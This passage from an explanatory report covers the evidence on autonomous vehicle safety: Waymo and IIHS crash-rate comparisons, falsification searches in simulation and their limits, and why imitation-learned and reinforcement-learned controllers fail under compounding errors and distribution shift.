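At the 2025 rate, 54 deaths correspond to 4.9 billion miles. A test of that length would still succeed only about half the time, because the car's death count is as likely to be above its expected value as below it. An 80% chance of success requires about 11 billion miles. If the car is 10% safer instead of 20%, the 4.9 billion miles becomes 22 billion.

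By the same arithmetic, it takes far fewer miles to show a large improvement in a common event. Human drivers have several injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet that avoids most of them can show it within a few million miles. The evidence on robotaxis is strong where the event is common and the improvement is large.

### What the robotaxi record supports

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

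| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. By the usual method for rare counts, 3 crashes are consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. However, Waymo needs a police report to place a crash in this category, and marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get one.

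*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a check on a company's account of its own safety. This preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. The main obstacle to a fair comparison was that robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736 crashes they assessed, from all companies, only 22% would or might have been reported by that standard.

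Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The results for particular types of crash were much less certain:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
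| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The cyclist row is consistent with Waymo's cars being anywhere from much safer to several times more dangerous around cyclists than human drivers are. Data from more driving has since narrowed that range. Waymo's newer figures, which count only crashes with a reported injury, include 9 crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

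The human crash rate used as a benchmark depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's figure includes a correction for unreported injury crashes and reflects the denser districts where its cars drive. The IIHS figure has no such correction and covers a wider area that includes Oakland. The studies also counted Waymo's crashes differently and over different years. Both still found large reductions in injury crashes in San Francisco, 90% by Waymo's method and about 76% by the IIHS method. For police-reportable crashes of all severities, the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35% there, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

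Empty cars also complicate the comparison, since they have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so the study could include companies that don't publish their mileage. Of the driverless crashes Jang compared, 28% involved an injury, against 66% of crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. But they can't explain all of Waymo's advantage. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

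Other critics object to using the average human driver as the standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA calls the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe", but defend the comparison because it measures robotaxis against the way people actually drive. The Governors Highway Safety Association makes the opposite complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, arguing that the public expects machines to be flawless but accepts the deaths human drivers cause. Both complaints are about how much safety to demand, and neither undermines the finding that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes than the drivers around them.

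### Deaths, new cities and new software

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. At the human rate in their data, the expected number was only about 1.1, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crash about a third of the time. With more than five times that mileage, Waymo still says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, so it includes deaths in the broader category of serious injuries.

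A record from one city is also limited evidence about another. In September 2025, Waymo left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison because the cars had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025). It has since added Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles. The IIHS study found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, but that rate comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, so it is almost no evidence of whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers there. Waymo's data also contain no appreciable snow, and the published comparison excludes freeways. A new city may combine unfamiliar road layouts with weather the cars have rarely driven in, and we can't tell from the Phoenix average how the controller will respond.

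The results also don't carry over to other companies' systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Crash rates can therefore differ greatly between self-driving systems, though this test doesn't show how Waymo's commercial rivals perform.

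Software updates create a similar problem within one company. The formula for failure-free miles assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's totals combine all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each.

Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes. In its first 5 million miles, it would have about 7 on average instead of 3. A statistical test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time would miss the change in about two cases out of three. If the release made serious crashes ten times as frequent, the most likely number of them in those 5 million miles would still be zero. Engineers would have better evidence, such as near misses and tests before release, than crash counts, but the fleet's good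 average would not by itself show that the new version is safe.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from. Liu and Feng argue in a 2024 commentary, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, that dangerous moments are so rare, and can involve so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They think this matters more than the shape of the distribution, the "long tail" of unusual situations that the field usually blames.

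Their mathematical argument concerns training. At each step, a training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the network's weights, and applies the average change. Suppose that only dangerous moments carry useful information and that the changes from ordinary driving cancel out on average. Ordinary examples then add nothing to the average except noise. If dangerous moments make up a fraction $10^{-r}$ of the data, Liu and Feng prove that

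$$\text{variance using all examples} \;\ge\; 10^{r} \times \text{variance using dangerous examples only}$$

If an event occurs in one example out of a million, *r* is 6, and leaving out the noise from ordinary driving reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million. A random batch of 1,000 examples has about a one in a thousand chance of containing such an event.

The theorem rests on idealised assumptions, including that the size of the changes is unrelated to whether a moment is dangerous. Liu and Feng consider this assumption plausible mainly at the start of training, so the exact factor of a million shouldn't be applied to a real car. Even without the theorem, a program can't learn much about events that its data hardly contain. In perception, Liu and Feng report that common objects often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing methods for rebalancing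 data usually work for ratios below a thousand to one.

The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Developers can train mainly on those moments, but someone first has to define and find them. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode" that compares the software's choices with a human driver's and flags differences. Liu and Feng also hope for networks that reason better from little data, since people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Developers can also generate dangerous scenes artificially, and *What can a search for failures in simulation find, and what does it miss?* examines how far that can replace miles on the road.

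### Hazards that nobody has listed

Developers can stage rare events that they know about on a test track. For example, they could stage a child running out from behind a van a thousand times. But they can't stage a hazard that nobody has thought of.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs because the system can't cope with a situation, even though no component has broken. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers are expected to make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, and to search for unknown ones until they have reason to think the risk from those is small too.

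Liu, Wang and colleagues found several previously unknown unsafe scenarios for Autoware.Universe in tests. Engineers can reproduce such a scenario and try to fix the failure, but they can't tell from it how many others remain.

Good–Turing estimation is a statistical method for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. This chance is roughly the share of events so far whose kind has appeared only once. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprising events, and 50 of them are the only one of their kind, the next surprise has about a 5% chance of being a new kind. But the estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it is least reliable when the fleet enters a new city. It also does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

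### Accepting the remaining risk

Developers can't show that no hazard remains, so they argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set out the argument in a safety case, which divides a main claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. Waymo's main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some risk. The company groups the possible hazards, sets a threshold that the system must meet for each group, and checks the evidence before deploying a new configuration.

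*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a smaller example, a drone that inspects underground mines. Its developers listed hazards, such as hitting the mine's structure or starting a fire. They used the list to derive safety requirements for a function that brings the drone back and lands it if its signal or something else fails. They then tested the drone in a laboratory and in simulated mines. A reader can check each step of this kind of safety argument, but the argument contains no evidence about hazards the developers left off the list, and the reader can't tell from it that they are missing.

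One argument for tolerating this comes from a RAND study, cited by Waymo, that modelled different launch dates. It found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That conclusion depends on the cars being safer at launch, which road testing struggles to establish beforehand. An early launch could also backfire. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that public anger after a crash could stop the industry altogether.

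Legislators have also chosen standards short of proof. The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to show an absence of unreasonable risk, and suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. Demonstrating that rate through road testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its standard at the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, which partly answers the complaint about comparing automated cars with drunk and distracted drivers. This standard is harder to test, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

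In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA, the federal regulator, does not examine how well an automated car drives before it goes on the road, though some states require permits. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls after deployment, so the quality of the reports matters a great deal. Since June 2025, its Standing General Order on crash reporting has used a damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, which excludes many trivial incidents. But as of July 2026, no national rule required companies to report how far their cars drive.

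In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving. Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. When a company doesn't, outside researchers can count its crashes but can't calculate whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

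## What can a search for failures in simulation find, and what does it miss?

Developers testing a car on the road have to wait for traffic to produce dangerous scenes. In a simulator, they can choose the scene, and a crash uses only computing time. Falsification searches simulated scenes for failures, and often finds them. But a crash in simulation doesn't prove that a real car would crash in the same scene, or show how many other failing scenes exist.

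### Scoring a run by its margin

A bare pass or fail gives a search program little to work with, because a comfortable success and a near miss look the same. Most falsification programs therefore compute the robustness of each run, which is its margin from violating the specification. Suppose that a car must stay at least 2 metres behind the car in front, and that the smallest gap during a run is 3.5 metres. The robustness is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. If the smallest gap had been 1.2 metres, the robustness would have been −0.8, and the negative sign marks a failure. In symbols:

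$$\rho = \min_t \big(\text{gap}(t) - 2\big)$$

Elimelech and colleagues describe robustness as the radius of the widest tube around a run's trajectory such that every trajectory inside the tube also satisfies the specification. In the example, the gap could have been up to 1.5 metres smaller at every moment without a violation. Falsification then becomes an optimisation problem, in which the program searches for the scene with the lowest robustness and stops once it finds one below zero.

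The score is harder to use when a specification has several requirements. If a run has to meet two, its robustness is the smaller of the two margins. A car that keeps 1.5 metres more than the minimum gap and drives 0.5 metres per second below the speed limit scores 0.5, although metres and metres per second can't sensibly be compared. The search would then concentrate on finding runs where the car speeds. Testers can rescale the margins, but their choice of scale affects which failures the search finds first.

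Robustness in this sense isn't well defined for the simulated track car, because the car's state includes its heading, steering angle and speed as well as its position, while the specification is about regions of the track. Elimelech and colleagues instead use the car's smallest distance from an obstacle or the track's edge. This distance guides the search towards collisions, but not towards runs in which the car stops for good halfway along the track.

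### Choosing the next scene

Random sampling draws each scene independently, so it doesn't use near misses to choose later scenes. But if the tester draws each kind of scene as often as it would occur in use, the share of sampled scenes in which the system fails is an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier runs to choose which scene to simulate next. After each run, a program updates a statistical model that predicts the margin in untested scenes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates a scene with a low predicted margin or high uncertainty. If the margins were 6, 4 and 1.5 metres when the lead car braked at 2, 4 and 6 metres per second squared, the program would probably try harder braking next. The method relies on similar scenes having similar margins, and it can perform poorly when they don't.

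Evolutionary search keeps a small population of scenes. It makes new ones by combining parts of two scenes or changing one slightly, and favours those with the smallest margins. Combining scenes doesn't always help. If two obstacle layouts each nearly cause a crash, a layout with half the obstacles from each may still be easy to drive through.

Tree search builds a run in short stretches instead of fixing the whole scene in advance. After one second of simulation, the lead car might brake, accelerate or hold its speed, so the program branches into three runs and extends the most promising ones. This suits events that unfold over time, such as another driver's actions, better than obstacle layouts, which are fixed before the run begins. Tree search also has trouble with liveness requirements, which say that something must eventually happen, because an unfinished run can't violate them.

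### Meta-planning

Elimelech and colleagues' own method, meta-planning, also grows a tree, but each point in the tree is an environment together with the complete run it produced. The name comes from motion planning, in which a program looks for a series of movements that takes a robot to a goal. In meta-planning, the program looks for a series of changes to the environment that makes the car fail.

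For the track car, the most elaborate version works as follows:

1. Place three obstacles at random, simulate the run, and store the layout, the car's path and its lidar images.
2. Choose a stored run to work from. In 80% of cases, this is the run in which the car came closest to a collision. In the other 20%, the program simulates a new random layout and chooses the stored run most similar to it, so that the search doesn't get stuck around one near miss.
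3. Pick one, two or three of the obstacles at random and shift each by a random amount.
4. Go through the stored run to find the first moment at which the lidar would have recorded something different.
5. Keep the run up to that moment, and simulate the rest again.
6. If the car crashes, stop. Otherwise, store the new run and go back to step 2.

Steps 4 and 5 save computing time because a distant obstacle can't affect the car until the lidar detects it. Suppose the program moves an obstacle from 10 units along the track to 11. With a top speed of 0.4 units per second and a lidar range of 2 units, roughly the first 20 seconds of the run stay the same, so the program can skip running the neural network about 20 times, once per second. Checking the old lidar images takes much less computing because it doesn't require running the controller or the physics.

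The researchers compared eight search methods on the track with three obstacles. They ran each method 20 times with different random seeds and counted the scenes it tried and its calls to the controller before the first crash.

| Method | What guides the search | Average scenes tried | Average controller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | nothing | 182 | 11,564 |
| Evolutionary search | distance to collision | 194 | 10,030 |
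| Bayesian optimisation | distance to collision | 123 | 7,901 |
| Meta-planning, obstacles moved anywhere | nothing | 135 | 7,192 |
| Meta-planning, obstacles shifted | nothing | 134 | 6,537 |
| Meta-planning from the nearest miss | distance to collision | 116 | 5,503 |
| Meta-planning with 20% exploration | distance to collision, similarity of layouts | 96 | 4,703 |
| The same, also comparing paths | distance to collision, similarity of layouts and paths | 89 | 4,524 |

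The last version needed 61% fewer controller calls than random sampling, mostly because it tried about half as many scenes. Calls per scene fell only from 64 to 51. Evolutionary search averaged 52 calls per scene, so reusing old runs may not account for all of that drop.

All the results come from one controller on one track, and twenty searches per method is a small sample. In random sampling, the number of scenes before the first crash has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of 182 has a standard error of about 41. If the other methods vary similarly, the difference between 182 and 89 is probably real, but chance could easily explain the difference between 96 and 89, as well as the advantage of Bayesian optimisation over random sampling. The researchers also ran Bayesian optimisation with its software's default settings and had to describe the obstacles in a way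 that didn't suit it, so a specialist might get better results with it.

### Better controllers are harder to falsify

Random sampling also gave a rough estimate of the controller's failure rate. The controller crashed in about one random layout in 180, even though it was trained on this track. If a controller crashed a thousand times less often, random sampling would need about 182,000 layouts and 11.6 million controller calls to find the first crash.

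Guided search can do better when small changes turn near misses into crashes, but often they don't. Elimelech and colleagues found that their car crashed only with particular combinations of obstacle positions. A small shift in one obstacle could make the car pass on the other side, which abruptly changed its distance from a collision. The failing layouts therefore formed small, scattered patches, and a search could get stuck at a near miss. As a controller improves, we should expect these patches to become smaller and fewer. The experiment used only one controller, so it doesn't show whether meta-planning's advantage would grow or shrink as the controller improved.

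Yusuf and Gaaloul compared learned and conventional controllers using S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool. They gave it eight requirements for three systems: an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. On average, S-TaLiRo found a violation in 26.25 of 30 searches for the conventional controllers and in 18.25 for the learned ones. For the steam condenser, it took 0.2 seconds with the conventional controller and an average of 73.9 seconds across four learned ones.

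The researchers attribute the difference to the complexity of learned controllers, but a simpler explanation may be that the conventional condenser controller fails in more situations, since S-TaLiRo found a violation almost instantly in all 30 searches. Slow falsification can mean that a system is hard to search or that it rarely fails, and search time alone doesn't show which.

### When a search finds nothing

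A search that finds no failure is also ambiguous. The system may have no failing scenes, or the program may have stopped too early or searched in the wrong place. With random sampling, a tester can at least use the formula from road testing. If 3,000 runs produce no failure, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for scenes drawn in the same way. The formula doesn't apply to a guided search, because its scenes aren't a random sample.

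The tester needs a coverage argument to conclude more from a clean result. This is a reason to think that the tested scenes represent all the others. One such argument uses a limit on how quickly the margin can change. Suppose that moving an obstacle by 1 centimetre could never change the car's margin by more than 5 centimetres. A run with a margin of 50 centimetres would then show that every position of that obstacle within 10 centimetres was also safe, and enough such runs could cover the whole track.

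The track car shows why this is difficult. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 units has about 2,500 positions for one obstacle and about 2.6 billion layouts for three. Even testing them all wouldn't rule out failures between grid points, because the car can switch sides after a tiny shift in an obstacle's position, so there is no useful limit on how quickly its margin changes. Elimelech and colleagues leave coverage guarantees for meta-planning to future work.

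Another approach combines search with formal proof. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) studies control programs that choose between several branches at each step. With 3 branches and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences. The method groups these sequences and uses reachability analysis to bound the robustness of each group. It discards the groups it can prove safe and searches the rest for failures. A search that finds no failure is then more informative, because the discarded groups have been proved to contain none.

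Tsujio and colleagues report that this method found failures up to 98% faster in tests on a water tank and an engine controller. It requires a model of the physics with a known error bound, so, like other formal proofs, it is hard to extend to a car in traffic.

### From the simulator to the road

When a car crashes in simulation, the cause may be the controller or the simulator. The track car's simulated lidar has no noise, and its physics has no variable for skidding. A camera simulator renders its images, and a network trained on photographs may respond to a rendering detail that no real road has. An error in the simulator can create failures that a real car wouldn't have, or hide real ones.

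*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) measured how often simulators agree. It tested three neural-network systems that use camera images to keep a car in its lane, in the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. In one example, one system drove the same 70-metre road with three bends in each simulator. It stayed in its lane in Udacity and left it in the other two.

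When the researchers searched for failures in a single simulator, on average only 47% of those they found were valid, meaning that they also occurred in other simulators. Their own program, MultiSim, raised the share to 70% by running each road in two simulators during the search and favouring roads on which the results agree. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and combines the results afterwards, reached 65%.

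More than half of the failures from a single simulator therefore depended on that simulator. Since the simulators differ in both their images and their physics, the figure doesn't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect, but all three could leave out the same thing, such as worn tyres. Giving less weight to failures on which the simulators disagree could also mean overlooking real defects, because the simulator that disagrees with the others may be the accurate one. Finding out which simulator is right about the 70-metre road would require building the road and driving it.

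*SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated driving tests, notes that drones have behaved differently in real and simulated versions of the same tests.

People are harder to simulate than sensors or tyres. A simulated pedestrian follows a fixed rule, such as crossing whenever the next car is more than four seconds away. A search can find a crash that depends on that rule, in which the pedestrian walks into a car that any real person would have seen. It can't find a crash in which someone hesitates halfway and turns back, unless the rule allows for that. To measure how much simulated people differ from real ones, researchers would have to compare them in the same dangerous moments. Such moments are rare, and nobody can ethically stage them with people who don't know about the danger.

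*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, doesn't record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place in the scene. A tester who asks for 50 pedestrians can't tell from the logs whether all 50 appeared.

### Identical tests with different results

Many simulators also give different results when a tester runs the same scene twice. Software engineers call such a test "flaky". *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation in CARLA between runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a recent study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky.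 Causes included bugs and the software that draws the images.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate of flaky tests, 1% to 5% depending on how a failed test is defined. The definition matters because it sets the limit between passing and failing, and a small variation changes the verdict only when the car is close to that limit. A falsification program searches for runs close to the limit, so its results may be flakier than those of ordinary tests.

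The variation comes from computing details unrelated to the scene. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several for a small wheeled robot, including rounding in the arithmetic, the order in which the computer handles events, message delays, and the time the neural network takes to run. If an image reaches the network a few milliseconds late, the steering command takes effect late too, and the closed loop can enlarge the difference.

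Suppose a scene causes a crash in one run out of ten. A tester who runs it once has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Repeating every scene 29 times would use up most of the time a clever search saves. It would be especially hard in CARLA, which needs powerful hardware and runs slowly.

Flaky simulators cause a further problem for meta-planning, which keeps the first part of an old run on the assumption that the car would drive it the same way again. Elimelech and colleagues tested the method only in a simulator without noise. Flakiness also makes crashes harder to explain. If an investigator removes an obstacle and the car no longer crashes, the reason may be the missing obstacle or the simulator's variation.

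Real cars don't repeat their runs exactly either, so some variation in a simulator is realistic. A tester can add sensor noise of a measured size and record the random seed to repeat the run. But variation caused by a busy processor doesn't represent anything on the road, and the tester can't reproduce it at will. Some commercial simulators are advertised as fully deterministic. Determinism would remove this problem, but it wouldn't make the simulated sensors, physics or people more accurate.

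### Replaying real incidents

Developers can avoid some of these problems by starting from a real incident. They reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings, run the same software in it, and check whether the simulated car does what the real one did. If it does, they vary the scene.

For example, suppose a van pulled out 20 metres ahead of a car, and the car stopped with 2 metres to spare. The car needed 18 metres to stop, so it would have hit the van if the van had pulled out 17 metres ahead. A simulated replay with the van moved closer can find this crash without anyone being hurt. Developers can also use the recording to check the simulator. If the simulated car stops with 4 metres to spare when the van pulls out at the original 20 metres, the simulator needs correcting, because its brakes are too good or its software reacts too soon.

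Developers can check a simulation of a real incident against its recording, which they can't do for an invented scene. But the check applies only to the conditions of the incident. A simulator that reproduces a stop on a dry road may still be wrong about the same stop on ice. The more developers change the recorded scene, the more they rely on parts of the simulator that the recording didn't test.

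The recorded movements of other road users become unrealistic sooner. Suppose that the developers replay the incident with new software that brakes half a second earlier, and that another car was following behind in the recording. If the simulator makes that car repeat its recorded path, it may hit the braking car from behind, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. To avoid this false crash, the developers have to replace the recorded driver with a model of how drivers react, and the result then depends on that model. A replay is therefore most reliable until the car's behaviour departs from the recording, and that often happens just before the part the developers want to know about.

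Replay also works well as a starting point for a search. Meta-planning changes one scene step by step, so a tester could start from a reconstructed near miss instead of a random layout. The search would then look for crashes close to something that has actually happened, but it would be less likely to find a hazard unlike any in the recordings. A search from random scenes is more likely to find such a hazard, if the simulator can represent it, though the developers would then have no recording to check the result against.

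## Why does a well-tuned controller still fail unexpectedly?

The simulated track car crashed in about one in 180 random layouts, although its designers had trained it on that track until it seemed to drive well. Training improves a controller's average performance on its training cases. A controller with a high average can still fail because small errors build up over a run, its surroundings later change, or it has learned to respond to the wrong things. Two controllers with the same average can also fail in different situations.

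### What training optimises

In imitation learning, the training program compares the controller's action $g(z_i)$ with the expert's action $u_i$ for each recorded observation $z_i$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{error}\big(g(z_i),\, u_i\big)$$

Suppose each error is between 0 and 1 and the average over a million examples is 0.001. Every action might be very slightly wrong, or 1,000 actions might be completely wrong and the rest perfect. The average also doesn't measure errors on observations that nobody recorded.

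Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it searches for the weights that give the highest average score. Suppose a careful controller scores 100 points on every run, while a faster one scores 101 on 999 runs out of 1,000 and crashes on the other, scoring −500. The faster controller averages 100.4, so training favours it. If a crash scored −1,000 instead, training would favour the careful controller, but only if crashes happened during training. If the faster controller crashes once in a million runs, 100,000 training runs have a 90% chance of containing no crash.

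Elimelech and colleagues note that neither method guarantees good behaviour on unusual cases. Other researchers build controllers that satisfy a specification by design, but this approach usually works only in simple scenarios.

### Small errors compound

A controller trained by imitation learns from the states the expert visited. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the controller drifts towards the edge, it has little to imitate there, and its next error is likely to be larger.

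Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let ε be the probability that the controller picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. If a run has *T* steps and each step costs at most 1, then

$$\text{controller's cost} \;\le\; \text{expert's cost} + \varepsilon T^2$$

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the extra cost can reach 10. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, it would be at most ε*T*, or 0.1.

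The expected cost is highest when all the mistakes come at the start. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps can mean a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and none afterwards. If the controller never recovers from that mistake, it incurs a cost of 1 on each of the 100 steps, so the expected cost is 10% of 100, or 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the expected cost is about 5.

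The formula is an upper limit, and many controllers do far better because they recover from small mistakes. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some problems the cost really does grow with the square of *T*. They proposed a training method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to prevent this:

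1. Record the expert and train a controller on the recordings.
2. Let the controller drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and return to step 2.

The data now include the controller's own mistakes and the expert's corrections. The extra cost is at most *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If *u* is 5, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. If one wrong action can send the car off a bridge, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the new limit is no better than the old one. The new limit also requires ε to be low in the states that the controller itself reaches, which may be harder to achieve.

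Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, including a racing game. On a real road, step 2 means letting an unfinished controller drive.

Steering poses a further problem because the angle can take any value. A chess program can choose exactly the same move as an expert, but a steering controller will almost never choose exactly the same angle, so it is almost always slightly wrong. The outcome depends on whether these errors shrink or grow. An error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

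Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in a stable system, where disturbances die away. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the expert's recordings. The right actions for one system destabilise the other, so a controller that imitates the expert closely will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of a system built to be difficult, a controller that did nothing eventually performed better than every trained one. The proof covers smooth, deterministic controllers and shows that hard cases exist, not that they are common. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that every method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings fails on some problems.

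Two common practices can prevent this growth, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025). The first is action chunking, in which the controller plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking at new observations, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. This works when the machine is stable without the controller's corrections, as a robot arm often is when a simpler program keeps it on its path. It suits a car in traffic less well, because the controller would not react to a pedestrian who stepped out mid-chunk until the chunk ended. The second practice is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording. The expert has to correct for them, so the recordings include recoveries without anyone having to let a half-trained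 controller drive.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the controller trains in the closed loop and learns from the results of its own mistakes. But it usually needs a simulator, which may differ from the real world, and the track car shows that training in the loop doesn't remove every failure.

### When conditions change

Compounding errors take a controller into unfamiliar states. A change in surroundings can do the same, such as when a car trained in sunny cities drives in snow. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use.

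Recent tests on robot arms have measured how much a shift can reduce performance. The arms run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. A high score is therefore evidence that a model performs well when conditions barely differ from those in training.

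Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. These are the success rates, in per cent, of four models that scored above 94 on the standard test:

| Model | Standard test | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
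| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera. Some tests moved it up to twice as far away or rotated it around the scene by tens of degrees. A person would still manage the task from those viewpoints, but the changes are larger than a knock to the camera mount would cause.

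OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the arm's wrist, which OpenVLA-OFT_w lacks, and this probably explains much of the difference between their camera results. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero.

Changes also reduced success more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. If one change cuts success from 100% to 80% and another cuts it to 70%, the two together should cut it to 56% if their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs each, and success was consistently lower than this calculation gives. An engineer who tests rain and darkness separately may therefore overestimate how well a controller will work on a rainy night.

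### Learning the wrong cue

A controller can also respond to something that merely accompanies the right action, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports it in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

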